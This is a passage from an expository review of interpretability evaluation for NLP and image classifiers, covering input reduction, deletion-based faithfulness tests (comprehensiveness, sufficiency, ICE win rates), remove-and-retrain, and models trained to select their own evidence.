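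Longpre and colleagues argue that such transfer is evidence against reliance on artifacts, because each dataset should have its own artifacts. This argument is only partly convincing. Crowd workers wrote the questions in both SQuAD and NewsQA, and may have favored the same kinds of facts. SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show clues with web snippets, had the least overlap with the other datasets. All the models in that test also started from the same pretrained BERT, so they may share tendencies that came from neither dataset.

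People can recognize some of the signal. The most common tokens in the non-empty fragments included "what", "who", "how" and "when", which also help readers narrow down the answer.

Feng and colleagues found transfer on SNLI as well. They took 50 reduced inputs from each of the three classes, produced with one model, and gave them to a model with a different architecture. The second model made the same prediction 81.3 percent of the time. If it had given every input the same default label, it would have matched only about a third of the predictions. Artifacts can explain the agreement, since both models learned from SNLI and could have come to associate the same words with each label. Feng and colleagues reported no figure for random fragments, so it isn't clear how much of the agreement came from the particular words that reduction kept.

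### Training on the leftovers

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi tried a different test. They reduced every claim in the training and test sets, attached the correct labels, and trained a new model on the result. If the reduced claims contain patterns that predict the label, the new model should do well. For comparison, they trained another model on random tokens from each claim, using as many tokens as the reduced claim had.

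| Dataset | Full claims, percent correct | Reduced claims, percent correct | Random tokens, percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CovidFact | 82.7 | 81.4 | 74.8 |
| FEVER | 96.2 | 94.1 | 79.4 |
| VitaminC | 94.2 | 90.7 | 72.2 |

The models trained on fragments lost only 1.3 to 3.5 points. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi conclude that the reduced claims contain valid statistical patterns in the datasets, even though people can't make sense of them.

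A serious objection to this conclusion is that the selection of tokens can itself encode the label. The claims were reduced in a way that guarantees the original model gives each reduced claim the same label it gave the full claim, and on FEVER that label was right 96.2 percent of the time. The original model was therefore already a rule for turning these fragments into mostly correct labels, and the new model, which had the same design, only had to learn a similar rule.

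Selecting which words to keep can create a pattern that the full claims lack. Suppose every claim contains both "is" and "the", so neither word helps to predict the label, but the original model leans slightly towards "supported" when it sees "is" and towards "refuted" when it sees "the". Reduction with signed scores will then tend to keep "is" in the claims the model calls supported and "the" in those it calls refuted. A new model could then predict the label from the remaining word. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi ranked tokens by the size of the gradient and ignored its sign, which makes this particular effect less likely. But they stopped deleting tokens when the predicted label was about to change, so the label still influenced which tokens remained.

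Even the random tokens carry some of this information, because their number depends on the label. In CovidFact, supported claims kept almost four times as many tokens as refuted ones. The model trained on full claims classified 56.9 percent of the random fragments correctly, while the model trained on random fragments classified 74.8 percent correctly. Some of that improvement may have come from counting tokens. Because the random fragments were the same length as the reduced claims, the remaining advantage of the reduced claims can't come from length, but it could come from which tokens were kept.

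Training on reduced claims and testing on full ones would avoid the problem, because nobody would have used a model's prediction to choose the test words. A model that had learned only patterns created by the word selection would fail on the full claims.

### Patterns people cannot see in images

An experiment on image classifiers does test on unaltered inputs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that cause a network to give the wrong label. They proposed that such changes work because they alter features that really do predict the label. With labels y of +1 and −1, they call a feature f useful if its average value of y × f(x) is above zero. It is non-robust if this correlation doesn't survive the worst small change δ that an adversary could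 make:

average of [ minimum over δ of y × f(x + δ) ] ≤ 0

They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, and altered each one imperceptibly so that a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. For example, an altered picture of a dog might still look like a dog to people, but the network would classify it as a cat. They then trained a new network on thousands of these pictures, each labelled with its wrong class. When they had chosen the wrong classes at random, the new network classified 63.3 percent of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When they always gave all pictures of one class the same wrong label, such as "cat" for dogs, the visible features were associated with the wrong label, but the network was still right 43.7 percent of the time.

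The labels can't have leaked into the test images here, so this is strong evidence that a dataset can contain predictive patterns people don't see. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on these patterns, no explanation can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. The same could be true of text, but the reduced claims don't show that it is, and words are harder to alter imperceptibly.

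Some odd predictions may reflect only one model's weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit predictive features from adversarial bugs, its term for blind spots in a particular set of weights. The overlap between Longpre's models with different seeds suggests that many reduced questions are not such bugs.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) describe the closest counterpart to input reduction in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They define overinterpretation as a model finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They repeatedly masked the least important pixels in CIFAR-10 images until 5 percent of the pixels remained. Four people could name the class of only 19.2 percent of these images. One network trained on full images correctly classified 92.48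 percent of the masked images, compared with 92.52 percent of full images.

New networks trained on the 5 percent subsets also reached about 92.5 percent accuracy, compared with 50.3 percent for random pixels. As in the fact-verification study, the original network's predictions determined which parts of the test inputs remained, so the same objection applies. Carter and colleagues also retrained with a second architecture, but this doesn't remove the objection, because any architecture might learn to use patterns that the selection process leaves in the inputs.

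Networks already trained on full images did poorly on each other's pixel subsets. One network classified 94.8 percent of its own subsets correctly, but a separately trained network of the same design classified only 25.8 percent of them correctly. Carter and colleagues think that each network learns different patterns from the many available. Transfer would also be low if the subsets mostly reflected quirks of the network that chose them. Reduced text transfers much better, perhaps because whole words, unlike scattered pixels, keep their meanings for any model of the language.

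### Enough for the answer, but not necessarily used

Even when a hypothesis contains an artifact that is enough to predict the correct label, a model that sees the full pair may still compare the hypothesis with the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) illustrate this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* with a thought experiment about a person who learns a task from examples that contain giveaways. A person who can't see the context has to use the giveaways, but one who can see it may learn to do the task properly.

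They tested this with RoBERTa on SNLI. The model was right 70 percent of the time when trained on hypotheses alone and 91 percent when trained on both sentences. They then chose 300 pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one pair, the hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise put her in a green field, which contradicted the hypothesis, and the new premise put her in the Sahara, which entailed it.

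On the edited pairs, a model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero. The RoBERTa model trained on both sentences scored about 73 percent, so it clearly used the premise. A word-counting model given both sentences scored 16 percent.

The title slightly overstates the result, though. When an edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment, RoBERTa was right only 42 percent of the time. Neutral hypotheses often contain added details or reasons, and these may have led the model to keep predicting "neutral" even after the new premise confirmed them. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the approach to more tasks and to models that learn from examples in the prompt. It found that models may still rely on part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

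Input reduction can't detect this difference, because it observes the model only after the rest of the question has gone. The question about the Broncos' practice ground shows why that matters. The passage says that the Broncos practised at Stanford University and the Panthers at San Jose State. Two invented models could both keep the answer "Stanford University" when the team's name disappears:

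| Team named in the question | Model that ignores the team | Model that assumes Stanford if no team is named |
|---|---|---|
| Broncos | Stanford | Stanford |
| none | Stanford | Stanford |
| Panthers | Stanford | San Jose State |

Deleting "Broncos" changes neither model's answer, so leave-one-out would give the name a low score in both cases. Replacing it with "Panthers" distinguishes the two models. Feng and colleagues report only the deletion, which shows that the model gave the same answer without the name, but not that it would have done so with a different name.

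The same applies to the words that remain. When only "did" is left, the model may fall back on the most prominent answer in the passage, whereas with the full question it may match "spend" and "money" to the sentence about Tesla's funds. In that case, the fragment would show how the model behaves when it falls back, but not how it answers complete questions. One can test whether a remaining word matters in the complete question by changing that word, or by changing the passage so that a different answer becomes correct, and checking whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

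## Deletion tests of faithfulness

Researchers also delete words to test whether a heatmap is faithful. If a model's answer depends on the highest-scoring words, its confidence should fall when those words are deleted and stay about the same when only those words are kept. These tests need no annotators, and their results don't depend on whether the words make sense to a person. However, many attribution methods also work by deleting words, so a method and its test can be almost the same calculation.

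### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues wrote the two formulas that most later studies use. Let r be the selected words, x∖r the text without them, and y the label the model predicted for the full text x. Then

comprehensiveness = f(y | x) − f(y | x∖r)

sufficiency = f(y | x) − f(y | r)

Both formulas measure a drop in the model's confidence, so good selections have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower score means the words are more sufficient. Either score is negative when removing part of the text makes the model more confident.

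The invented classifier that adds 3 to its logit for "great" or "wonderful", but only once, shows how the two tests can disagree. These are the scores for three selections from "a great wonderful film":

| Selected words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| film | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| great | 0 | 0.02 |
| great, wonderful | 0.59 | 0.02 |

Comprehensiveness ranks "film" above "great", and sufficiency ranks "great" far above "film". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals can occur between any two of three common tests. The third is infidelity, which checks whether the scores predict the effect of a change to the input. For deleted words, it is

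infidelity = average of [(sum of the deleted words' scores) − (fall in confidence)]²

Lower infidelity is better, but the result depends on which deletions are averaged. If the test deletes one word at a time, leave-one-out scores have an infidelity of exactly zero, because each score is the fall in confidence when that word is deleted. If the test deletes "great" and "wonderful" together, the same scores predict no fall, but confidence actually falls by 0.59.

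Shanklin and colleagues argue that these disagreements reflect more than errors in measuring one fixed quantity. The usual definition of faithfulness leaves open how to read an explanation as a claim about the model, which changes to the input would test that claim, and how to combine the results. They think the purpose of the explanation should settle as much of this as possible. Their example is the notice that lenders in the United States must send to rejected applicants, listing the principal reasons for the decision. They examined one bank's proposed method for choosing these reasons and found that the lending setting justified some of the method's choices but left others open.

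### Deletion curves

Both formulas need a fixed number of selected words. DeYoung and colleagues first set it to the average length of a human rationale in each dataset. They also proposed averaging the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens. A deletion curve plots the model's confidence against the number of deleted words, and the average fall in confidence corresponds to the area above the curve. An early drop means the top-ranked words mattered to the prediction.

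Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, delete words one at a time until none of the n words is left:

average comprehensiveness = [1 / (n + 1)] × Σₖ [f(y | x) − f(y | x without the top k words)]

where k runs from 0 to n. The next table applies this to the toy classifier. Shapley values rank the words "great", "wonderful", "film", "a", and leave-one-out ranks them "film", "a", "great", "wonderful". (Ties go to whichever word comes first in the text.)

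| Words deleted | Fall, Shapley order | Fall, leave-one-out order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.14 |

Leave-one-out scores better than the Shapley order at the first deletion but worse at the next two. Averaging over the whole curve therefore reduces the problem of redundant words, which a test of one deletion can't detect. Sufficiency has a matching curve that starts from an empty text and adds the top-ranked words first. Its average, where lower is better, is 0.13 for the Shapley order and 0.36 for leave-one-out, so the Shapley order does better on average on both curves.

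DeYoung and colleagues applied the averaged tests to the classifiers whose scores they had compared with human rationales. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency:

| Method | Film reviews | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129; 0.097 | 0.037; 0.122 | 0.105; 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142; 0.112 | 0.059; 0.136 | 0.180; 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187; 0.093 | 0.212; 0.014 | 0.437; 0.389 |
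| Random order | 0.058; 0.330 | 0.034; 0.122 | 0.081; 0.487 |

LIME had the best result in every column. On film reviews, however, attention agreed best with human rationales, and LIME agreed with them barely more than random scores did. The words that affected this classifier most were therefore not the ones annotators tended to mark. On FEVER, ranking words by attention did about as well as ranking them randomly on both tests, and on e-SNLI, attention's top words preserved less of the model's confidence than random words did.

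### Methods that resemble their tests

If the selection r is a single word, its comprehensiveness is that word's leave-one-out score. Testing leave-one-out by deleting its top word therefore only confirms that the word has the highest leave-one-out score.

Input reduction similarly favors words with a low sufficiency score, because the confidence on the full text is fixed and the method looks for a few words that keep confidence high. In the Tesla example, cutting the question to "did" raised the model's confidence from 0.78 to 0.91, so the sufficiency of "did" is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. The complete question scores 0, so by this test "did" is a better explanation than the complete question.

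The number is correct, but it doesn't show that "did" was important in the full question. Comprehensiveness might have exposed the difference if deleting only "did" had left the confidence near 0.78, but Feng and colleagues didn't report the confidence after that deletion.

Sun's version of the tests counts changed predictions instead of lost confidence. A selection is sufficient if the model's label stays the same. Input reduction uses the same rule to decide whether to continue. "Dancing" would therefore pass, despite the large fall in the model's confidence. Sun averages over selections of different sizes, so a single fragment that happens to preserve the label counts for less, and gives every method the same number of words to delete.

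Zhou and Shah ask why researchers don't simply search for the ranking with the best test result. They prove that leave-one-out is already the best possible method on two tests. One asks whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the label, and the other compares the ranking of the scores with the ranking of the effects of single deletions. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they used a beam search that builds a ranking word by word, maximising the first average minus the second. They ran it on a RoBERTa classifier for film-review sentences averaging 19 words:

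| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Share of words deleted before the label changes, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.2 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28.1 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 39.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 40.6 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 54.5 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72.3 |

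The search performed best on the two tests it optimised, as expected, and also on the third, which it did not optimise. It took 4.37 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 for LIME. The narrowest version of the search took 0.38 seconds and still outperformed LIME on both of the tests it optimised.

A search like this could exploit oddities of the model, and Zhou and Shah cite Feng's fragments as a reason to worry. If a word ranked high only because of one odd fragment, a slightly different ranking should do much worse. Zhou and Shah therefore added random noise to the rankings and repeated the tests. The search's results worsened slightly faster than those of other methods on some tests but remained better, so Zhou and Shah conclude that the search exploits the model at most slightly. The two rankings they print highlight sentiment words such as "worthy" and "stupid".

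This is reassuring for sentiment analysis, where Feng and colleagues also thought one word might be enough for a reader. It's less clear that the same search would avoid "did" in a question about a passage. To rank high in Zhou and Shah's search, a word must be useful in selections of many sizes, both when added and when removed, whereas "did" only had to preserve one answer by itself. But they didn't try the search on question answering.

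In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared search methods with established methods on six text-classification datasets, limiting how many times each could run the model. Their baseline tried random selections of words and kept the one with the best test result. Only their own search method, which improves several candidate selections in parallel, consistently beat this baseline; LIME and integrated gradients did not. A method can therefore do well on these tests by trying many selections, without any theory of what makes a word important.

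A method can also be trained on the test itself. Rezaee and colleagues train their network to select prompt sentences that fit the response while the unselected sentences fit it badly. Their objective is close to Zhou and Shah's, except that a second model measures the fit instead of the language model under study. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a different test, which checks whether a method's scores add up to the change in the model's output from a baseline. Complete methods such as integrated gradients pass it automatically.

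Circular tests are still useful. They show directly what the model does without certain words, and searching for a short list of influential words is reasonable if that list is the goal. They can also show that a method has failed, when deleting its top words affects the model no more than deleting random ones. But they can't show that one definition of importance is better than another, because each definition tends to score best on the test that resembles it.

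### Random words as a baseline

In the March preprint *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) build their evaluation around the comparison with random words. Their criticism that DeYoung's benchmark lacks one is not quite fair, because DeYoung and colleagues did report the average results of random orders. *ICE* adds a comparison for each text, repeated with two ways of removing words.

It first measures how much of the model's confidence the selected words retain:

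retention = (score with only the selected words − score with empty text) / (score with full text − score with empty text)

A retention of 1 means that the selected words score the same as the full text, and 0 means that they score the same as an empty text. In the paper's example, a model labels "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive with a score of 0.78, while an empty text scores 0.50. The selected words are "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words leaves a score of 0.72, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. Replacing the other words with tokens from other texts gives "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61 and lowers retention to 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39.

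Next, the program draws 50 random selections of the same size and counts how many retain less than the chosen words do. This percentage is the win rate. In the example it is 92 percent under deletion and 68 percent under replacement. Basu and Chakraborty call a method faithful if its win rate is above 60 percent, weakly faithful from 55, near-random from 50, and anti-faithful below 50. (They label the 68 percent "weakly faithful", which contradicts their own scale.)

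In the Tesla example, it would help to know the model's confidence when given the passage without a question. If that confidence had been 0.50, the retention of "did" would be 0.41 / 0.28 = 1.46, which would look excellent. If it had been 0.91, the retention would be zero. Comparing "did" with other single words from the question would then show whether "did" was special.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets: short film-review sentences (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), sentence pairs (e-SNLI) and news topics (AG News). They selected the top 20 percent of tokens by attention or by gradient, in 500 examples per dataset. These are the win rates for attention, in percent, under deletion and then under replacement:

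| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6; 52.4 | 44.0; 38.3 | 64.0; 68.2 | 70.8; 73.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4; 45.5 | 50.3; 49.4 | 66.6; 65.5 | 57.0; 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2; 52.7 | 71.3; 91.8 | 86.4; 42.6 | 56.0; 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2; 51.5 | 52.5; 75.3 | 85.2; 74.0 | 47.5; 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4; 59.6 | 94.9; 96.3 | 77.3; 77.5 | 62.2; 59.8 |
| Mistral | 57.5; 56.1 | 83.8; 89.8 | 71.1; 67.5 | 51.7; 42.7 |
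| DeepSeek | 62.2; 53.9 | 84.6; 80.5 | 63.7; 65.5 | 49.4; 46.7 |

Most pairs of figures are close, but in 5 of the 28, switching from deletion to replacement moves the win rate across the 55 percent line. The largest gap is 44 points, for attention in Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. The gradient's win rate there was about 83 percent both ways, so attention is slightly better than the gradient on one test and much worse on the other. Win rates for long reviews are often higher with replacement, probably because deleting four-fifths of a review damages it badly.

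Across both attribution methods, 18 of the 56 combinations tested with deletion had win rates below 50 percent. Fourteen of the 18 used the gradient, and they made up half of all gradient combinations. Some of the 18 results do not clearly show worse performance than random selection, since nine were within five points of 50 percent and the paper gives a margin of error of plus or minus 5.5 points for a win rate of 34.2 percent. The program also counts ties as losses, so even a random selection would win slightly less than half the time.

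The clearest failures are sentences in which the gradient for Llama 3.1 selected words like "a" instead of "gorgeous" or "funny". In the four examples the paper prints, the selected words preserved the model's confidence no better than any of the random selections, so the fault lay with the attribution method. A heatmap that highlights "a" looks as meaningless as the fragment "did", but the model kept its answer when only "did" remained, so in that case the strange behaviour was the model's.

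### Human rationales and the limits of ICE

For three of the models on e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty also found no detectable link between how closely a selection matches human rationales and how faithful it is. They compared each selection's overlap with the annotators' words to its win rate. The correlations ranged from −0.018 to 0.033, and none was distinguishable from zero.

With about 400 sentence pairs per model, the study would probably have detected a correlation of 0.14, but could easily have missed a smaller one. Both measures are also noisy because the texts are so short that a fifth of the tokens is only a few words, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. The result comes from one dataset and compares texts under the same method, so it leaves open whether methods that agree better with humans are also more faithful on average.

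The wording of the prompt also affects the results. GPT-2's win rate for attention on SST-2 ranged from 43.4 to 72.7 percent across five prompts for the same classification task. Its win rate for gradient on e-SNLI ranged from 14.7 to 68.6 percent across three prompts, but its accuracy with those prompts was only 31 to 34 percent, about chance for three labels. An explanation of a guess may still be faithful, but it is little help in understanding how a competent model uses evidence.

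One discrepancy is harder to explain. For GPT-2 on French reviews, the main results give attention a win rate of 15.8 percent under deletion, which indicates a severe failure. A separate analysis of selection sizes gives 49.0 percent, which is close to chance, even though both use the top 20 percent of tokens.

The researchers acknowledge that they averaged attention over all layers and left out integrated gradients for the larger models because it needed too much memory. Their replacement tokens can also carry traces of the label. On GPT-2, using a placeholder instead of deletion lowered attention's win rate from 59.8 to 12.9 percent. They reasonably excluded placeholders because these produced degenerate output, but the reported gap between two removal methods therefore depends on which two they kept. The models are also small and were released between 2019 and 2025.

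A separate study of BERT, which included LIME and integrated gradients, tested whether each explanation beat randomly chosen words by more than chance would explain. In 17 of 20 combinations of method and dataset, no explanation did. However, the test could not have detected only a few good explanations. With 100 random selections per text, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. After the standard correction for 500 simultaneous tests, at least 50 texts must reach that minimum before any of them counts as significant.

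### Other rankings on language models

Different evaluations rank different methods best. DeYoung and colleagues found gradients more comprehensive than attention on most of their datasets, while attention usually did better in ICE's deletion tests on short sentences. In ICE's tests on BERT, LIME had the best retention for short film-review sentences, at 0.617, but only 0.182 for long reviews, where the gradient had 0.519. The studies differ in models, selection sizes and scoring, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting rankings.

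Several recent rankings come from researchers presenting their own method. *DePass* (2025) divides a model's computation into contributions from each token. It reports better comprehensiveness and sufficiency than other methods on Qwen-2-7B, with further tests on four other Qwen and Llama models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* also reports better deletion-test results for its own graph. These results fairly demonstrate that a method finds influential text, but they are weaker evidence for a general ranking because a method's developers also choose which methods to compare it with and how the test removes text.

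*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses deletion tests to find out whether removing attention layers from a language model makes its explanations less faithful. It applies LIME and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only the model's outputs, partly because such methods tend to do well on these tests. Choosing them for that reason would be circular if the paper were comparing explanation methods, but it compares models and keeps the methods the same. Even so, a lower score could mean either that the method describes the smaller model less accurately or that the smaller model reacts differently to text with half its words missing.

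Basu and Chakraborty give the most direct evidence that raw scores can mislead on larger models. In 120 comparisons, they scored steps in chains of thought from ten models, counting a raw score above 0.5 or a win rate above 55 percent as a pass. The two verdicts differed in 53 comparisons, and in 49 of these only the raw score passed. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on sentiment, comprehensiveness was high, at 0.86, but the win rate was 20 percent, meaning that deleting randomly chosen steps usually did at least as much damage. The number of disagreements depends on the two cutoffs, but a gap this wide would persist under most reasonable choices.

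## Unfamiliar inputs and tests with a known answer

Suppose that deleting "best" from the comedy review lowers the invented classifier's confidence in "positive" from 0.91 to 0.66. The classifier may have used the word as evidence for the label, or it may have reacted to an out-of-distribution input, a sentence unlike those it learned from. Comparing the drop with the effect of random deletions, as Basu and Chakraborty do in *ICE*, only partly separates these explanations. Random deletions also produce odd sentences, but these may not be equally odd, and some of the study's verdicts depended on how words were removed.

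Some researchers deal with this by making incomplete text familiar to the model. Others train a model to rely on a word they have chosen, so they know in advance which word should score highest.

### What unfamiliar text does to a score

Hase and colleagues think people usually describe the problem wrongly. They argue that, for a single trained model, removing the words undoubtedly caused the prediction to change. Asking what the model would have done if it were used to such text means asking about a different model.

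Their own objection is that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the data do little to determine how the model treats unfamiliar text. The random seed and the designers' choices therefore have more influence there. Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model that learns to label single words, where each word is scored by replacing it with BERT's mask token. Every score then depends on the model's output for the mask token by itself, an input that never appeared in the labelled data. Suppose two copies of the model both give "superb" a probability of 0.95 for "positive", but one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90. "Superb" scores 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

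Their remedy, counterfactual training, adds a copy of each text to the training batch. The copy keeps the original label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

Feng's entropy reward also used fragments in training, but it discourages confidence on them however often each label goes with them. Counterfactual training minimises −log f(y | fragment), which teaches the model those label frequencies. If a fragment is equally common with all three SNLI labels, the ideal confidence in each is one in three. If it contains "nobody", the data may justify high confidence in contradiction, so the model can go on using a dataset artifact.

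Hase and colleagues first removed the same random tokens in five ways and compared the models' accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they replaced tokens with the mask token or blocked the model's attention to them. For BERT on short film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with embeddings set to zero than with the mask token. For RoBERTa, deleting tokens and closing the gap was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention. Averaging over plausible replacements was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. Counterfactual training added up to 22.9 points to BERT's accuracy on SNLI pairs with tokens removed, and it almost eliminated the differences between the removal methods it covered.

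It also changed the results of the deletion tests. These are averages for BERT on SNLI, in percentage points, before and after counterfactual training:

| Method | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 → 32.9 | 34.0 → 43.2 |
| LIME | 20.0 → 27.1 | 82.2 → 75.3 |
| Anchors | 11.9 → 31.0 | 55.7 → 48.9 |
| Best of many random selections | −1.5 → 15.4 | 87.4 → 84.6 |

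Anchors is a method that finds words that nearly always keep the prediction the same when the other words change. It scored better than LIME on sufficiency before the extra training and worse afterwards, so unfamiliar text can affect which method scores best.

The last row is relevant to Feng's fragments. With standard training, trying random selections was enough to find fragments on which the model was slightly more confident than on the full text. After counterfactual training, the model was 15 points less confident on the best fragments than on the full text. This suggests that some fragments had preserved the prediction only because the model had never learned to handle fragments. But on the four other datasets in the main results, the sufficiency of the best random selections changed by less than five points, so this can't be the whole explanation.

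Comprehensiveness often fell too. On BoolQ, it dropped from 55.8 to 31.6 for the best random selections. Hase and colleagues take such changes as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had distorted the earlier scores. Alternatively, training on fragments may have taught the model to rely on more of the text, so that losing any particular words did less harm. In that case, the earlier scores may have been right for the earlier model.

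### Retraining after every removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Experimenters rank the features of every example by importance, remove the top-ranked share from each, train a new model on what is left and measure its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on damaged examples, they are not unfamiliar inputs when it is tested. If accuracy falls, the removed features carried information about the label.

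The benchmark trains a model five times for each method at each level of removal, so testing four methods at ten levels would take 200 training runs. On artificial data, accuracy held steady until 75 percent of the features had been removed, the point at which removal reached the informative ones.

However, retraining changes what ROAR measures. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR is more an indicator of whether a method finds a dataset's key features than a measure of one particular model. A model might rely entirely on "great" and ignore "wonderful". If experimenters removed "great" from every review, a new model could learn to use "wonderful" and do just as well. ROAR would then rate "great" as unimportant, which is true of the dataset but false of the original model.

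*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warns that a retrained image classifier can also use the positions of the missing pixels as clues to the label. Suppose a method always selects the first word of a positive review and the last word of a negative one. A new model trained on the masked reviews could then infer the label from the mask's position, and its high accuracy would suggest that the method had found nothing important. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another bias related to how blurry an image heatmap is.

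Redundant words need a different fix. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) made the procedure recursive in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They masked the top-ranked tokens, retrained the model, computed new scores on the masked text and repeated the process. In "a great wonderful film", a method might rank "great" first and "wonderful" last because "wonderful" adds nothing once "great" is there. If experimenters kept that ranking, they would mask "film" and "a" before "wonderful", and accuracy would stay high. Computing new scores after retraining should move "wonderful" to the top.

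A method passes this test if masking its chosen tokens lowers performance more than masking random ones. Madsen and colleagues tried four importance measures on eight datasets, with an attention-based LSTM and with RoBERTa. Contrary to earlier evaluations, they found that faithfulness depended on both the model and the task, so a method that passes on one classifier may fail on another.

### Fine-tuning on incomplete text

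*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) masks tokens during fine-tuning to prepare the model for missing words, which takes less compute than retraining it after every removal. Experimenters can then use the same model throughout as they mask, say, the top 10 percent of tokens, recompute the importance scores, mask another 10 percent and continue until nothing is left. At each step, a statistical test checks for masked inputs that are still out of distribution. Unlike ROAR, this method tests the fine-tuned model itself, but the results don't cover an ordinary model already in use.

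*F-Fidelity* (2024) also fine-tunes on perturbed inputs, and it tests whether its measure ranks explanations correctly. The test adds increasing amounts of random noise to an explanation method's output, which produces a series of explanations whose correct order is known. Across images, time series and text, *F-Fidelity* recovered that order more reliably than existing measures. The paper also reports that, for a faithful method, the measure can reveal how many features the true explanation contains.

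This is good evidence that the measure can detect damage to an explanation, but weaker evidence that it can help choose between LIME and integrated gradients, because neither is a noisy copy of the other. The known order also assumes that the original explanation was good enough for noise to make it worse.

### Models trained to explain themselves

A model can also learn to select its evidence while it learns the task. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, call their version sufficient subset training. The model produces a label and a number between 0 and 1 for every token, and it selects the tokens that score at least 0.5. It then processes the text again with all the other tokens replaced. Training minimises

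prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × size loss

The faithfulness loss is high when the selected tokens no longer produce the label the model gave the full text. The size loss discourages long selections. Searching for short selections after training is hard because, as Bassan and colleagues prove, finding the smallest sufficient set in a neural network is NP-complete even when a fixed placeholder replaces the unselected tokens. An efficient exact method is therefore unlikely to exist.

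They compared BERT models trained this way with Carter's sufficient input subsets, applied to ordinary BERT models. Each cell gives the average share of the text selected, then how often the label survived, both in percent:

| Method | What fills the gaps | Long film reviews (IMDB) | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient input subsets | Mask token | 22.6; 97.9 | 12.7; 49.3 |
| Sufficient subset training | Mask token | 29.0; 98.1 | 39.0; 95.9 |
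| Sufficient input subsets | Random tokens | 22.6; 89.0 | 12.7; 44.8 |
| Sufficient subset training | Random tokens | 49.7; 95.7 | 53.7; 95.4 |

Accuracy on the tasks fell by less than one point. The new method takes about a millisecond per text, while Carter's search takes 15 to 23 seconds. But on film reviews with the mask token, Carter's selections were shorter and preserved the label about as often, so speed was the only clear gain. His 49.3 percent on SNLI is surprisingly low for a method that keeps only words found to be sufficient, and it may be because the search and the test removed words differently.

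The selections in the last row may be partly arbitrary. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues found that the model selected half the input when the size loss had almost no weight, probably because random initialisation had left it there. The selections in the last row, 49.7 and 53.7 percent, are also close to half.

In one negative review, the version trained with the mask token selected "found this", "off" and "Don't". Bassan and colleagues call the selection intuitive, which is fair for "Don't" but overstated for the rest. They did not test the selections on people. The training could also produce a selector that signals the label through punctuation, a problem Jacovi and Goldberg describe, because the faithfulness loss rewards any words from which the model can reproduce its label.

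Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply the idea of training on text with missing words to a current language model. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. It learns by restoring masked tokens, and the share masked varies at random, so its training includes text with almost any number of words missing. They argue that the mask token therefore comes to mean "no information here", which gives integrated gradients the natural baseline that text otherwise lacks.

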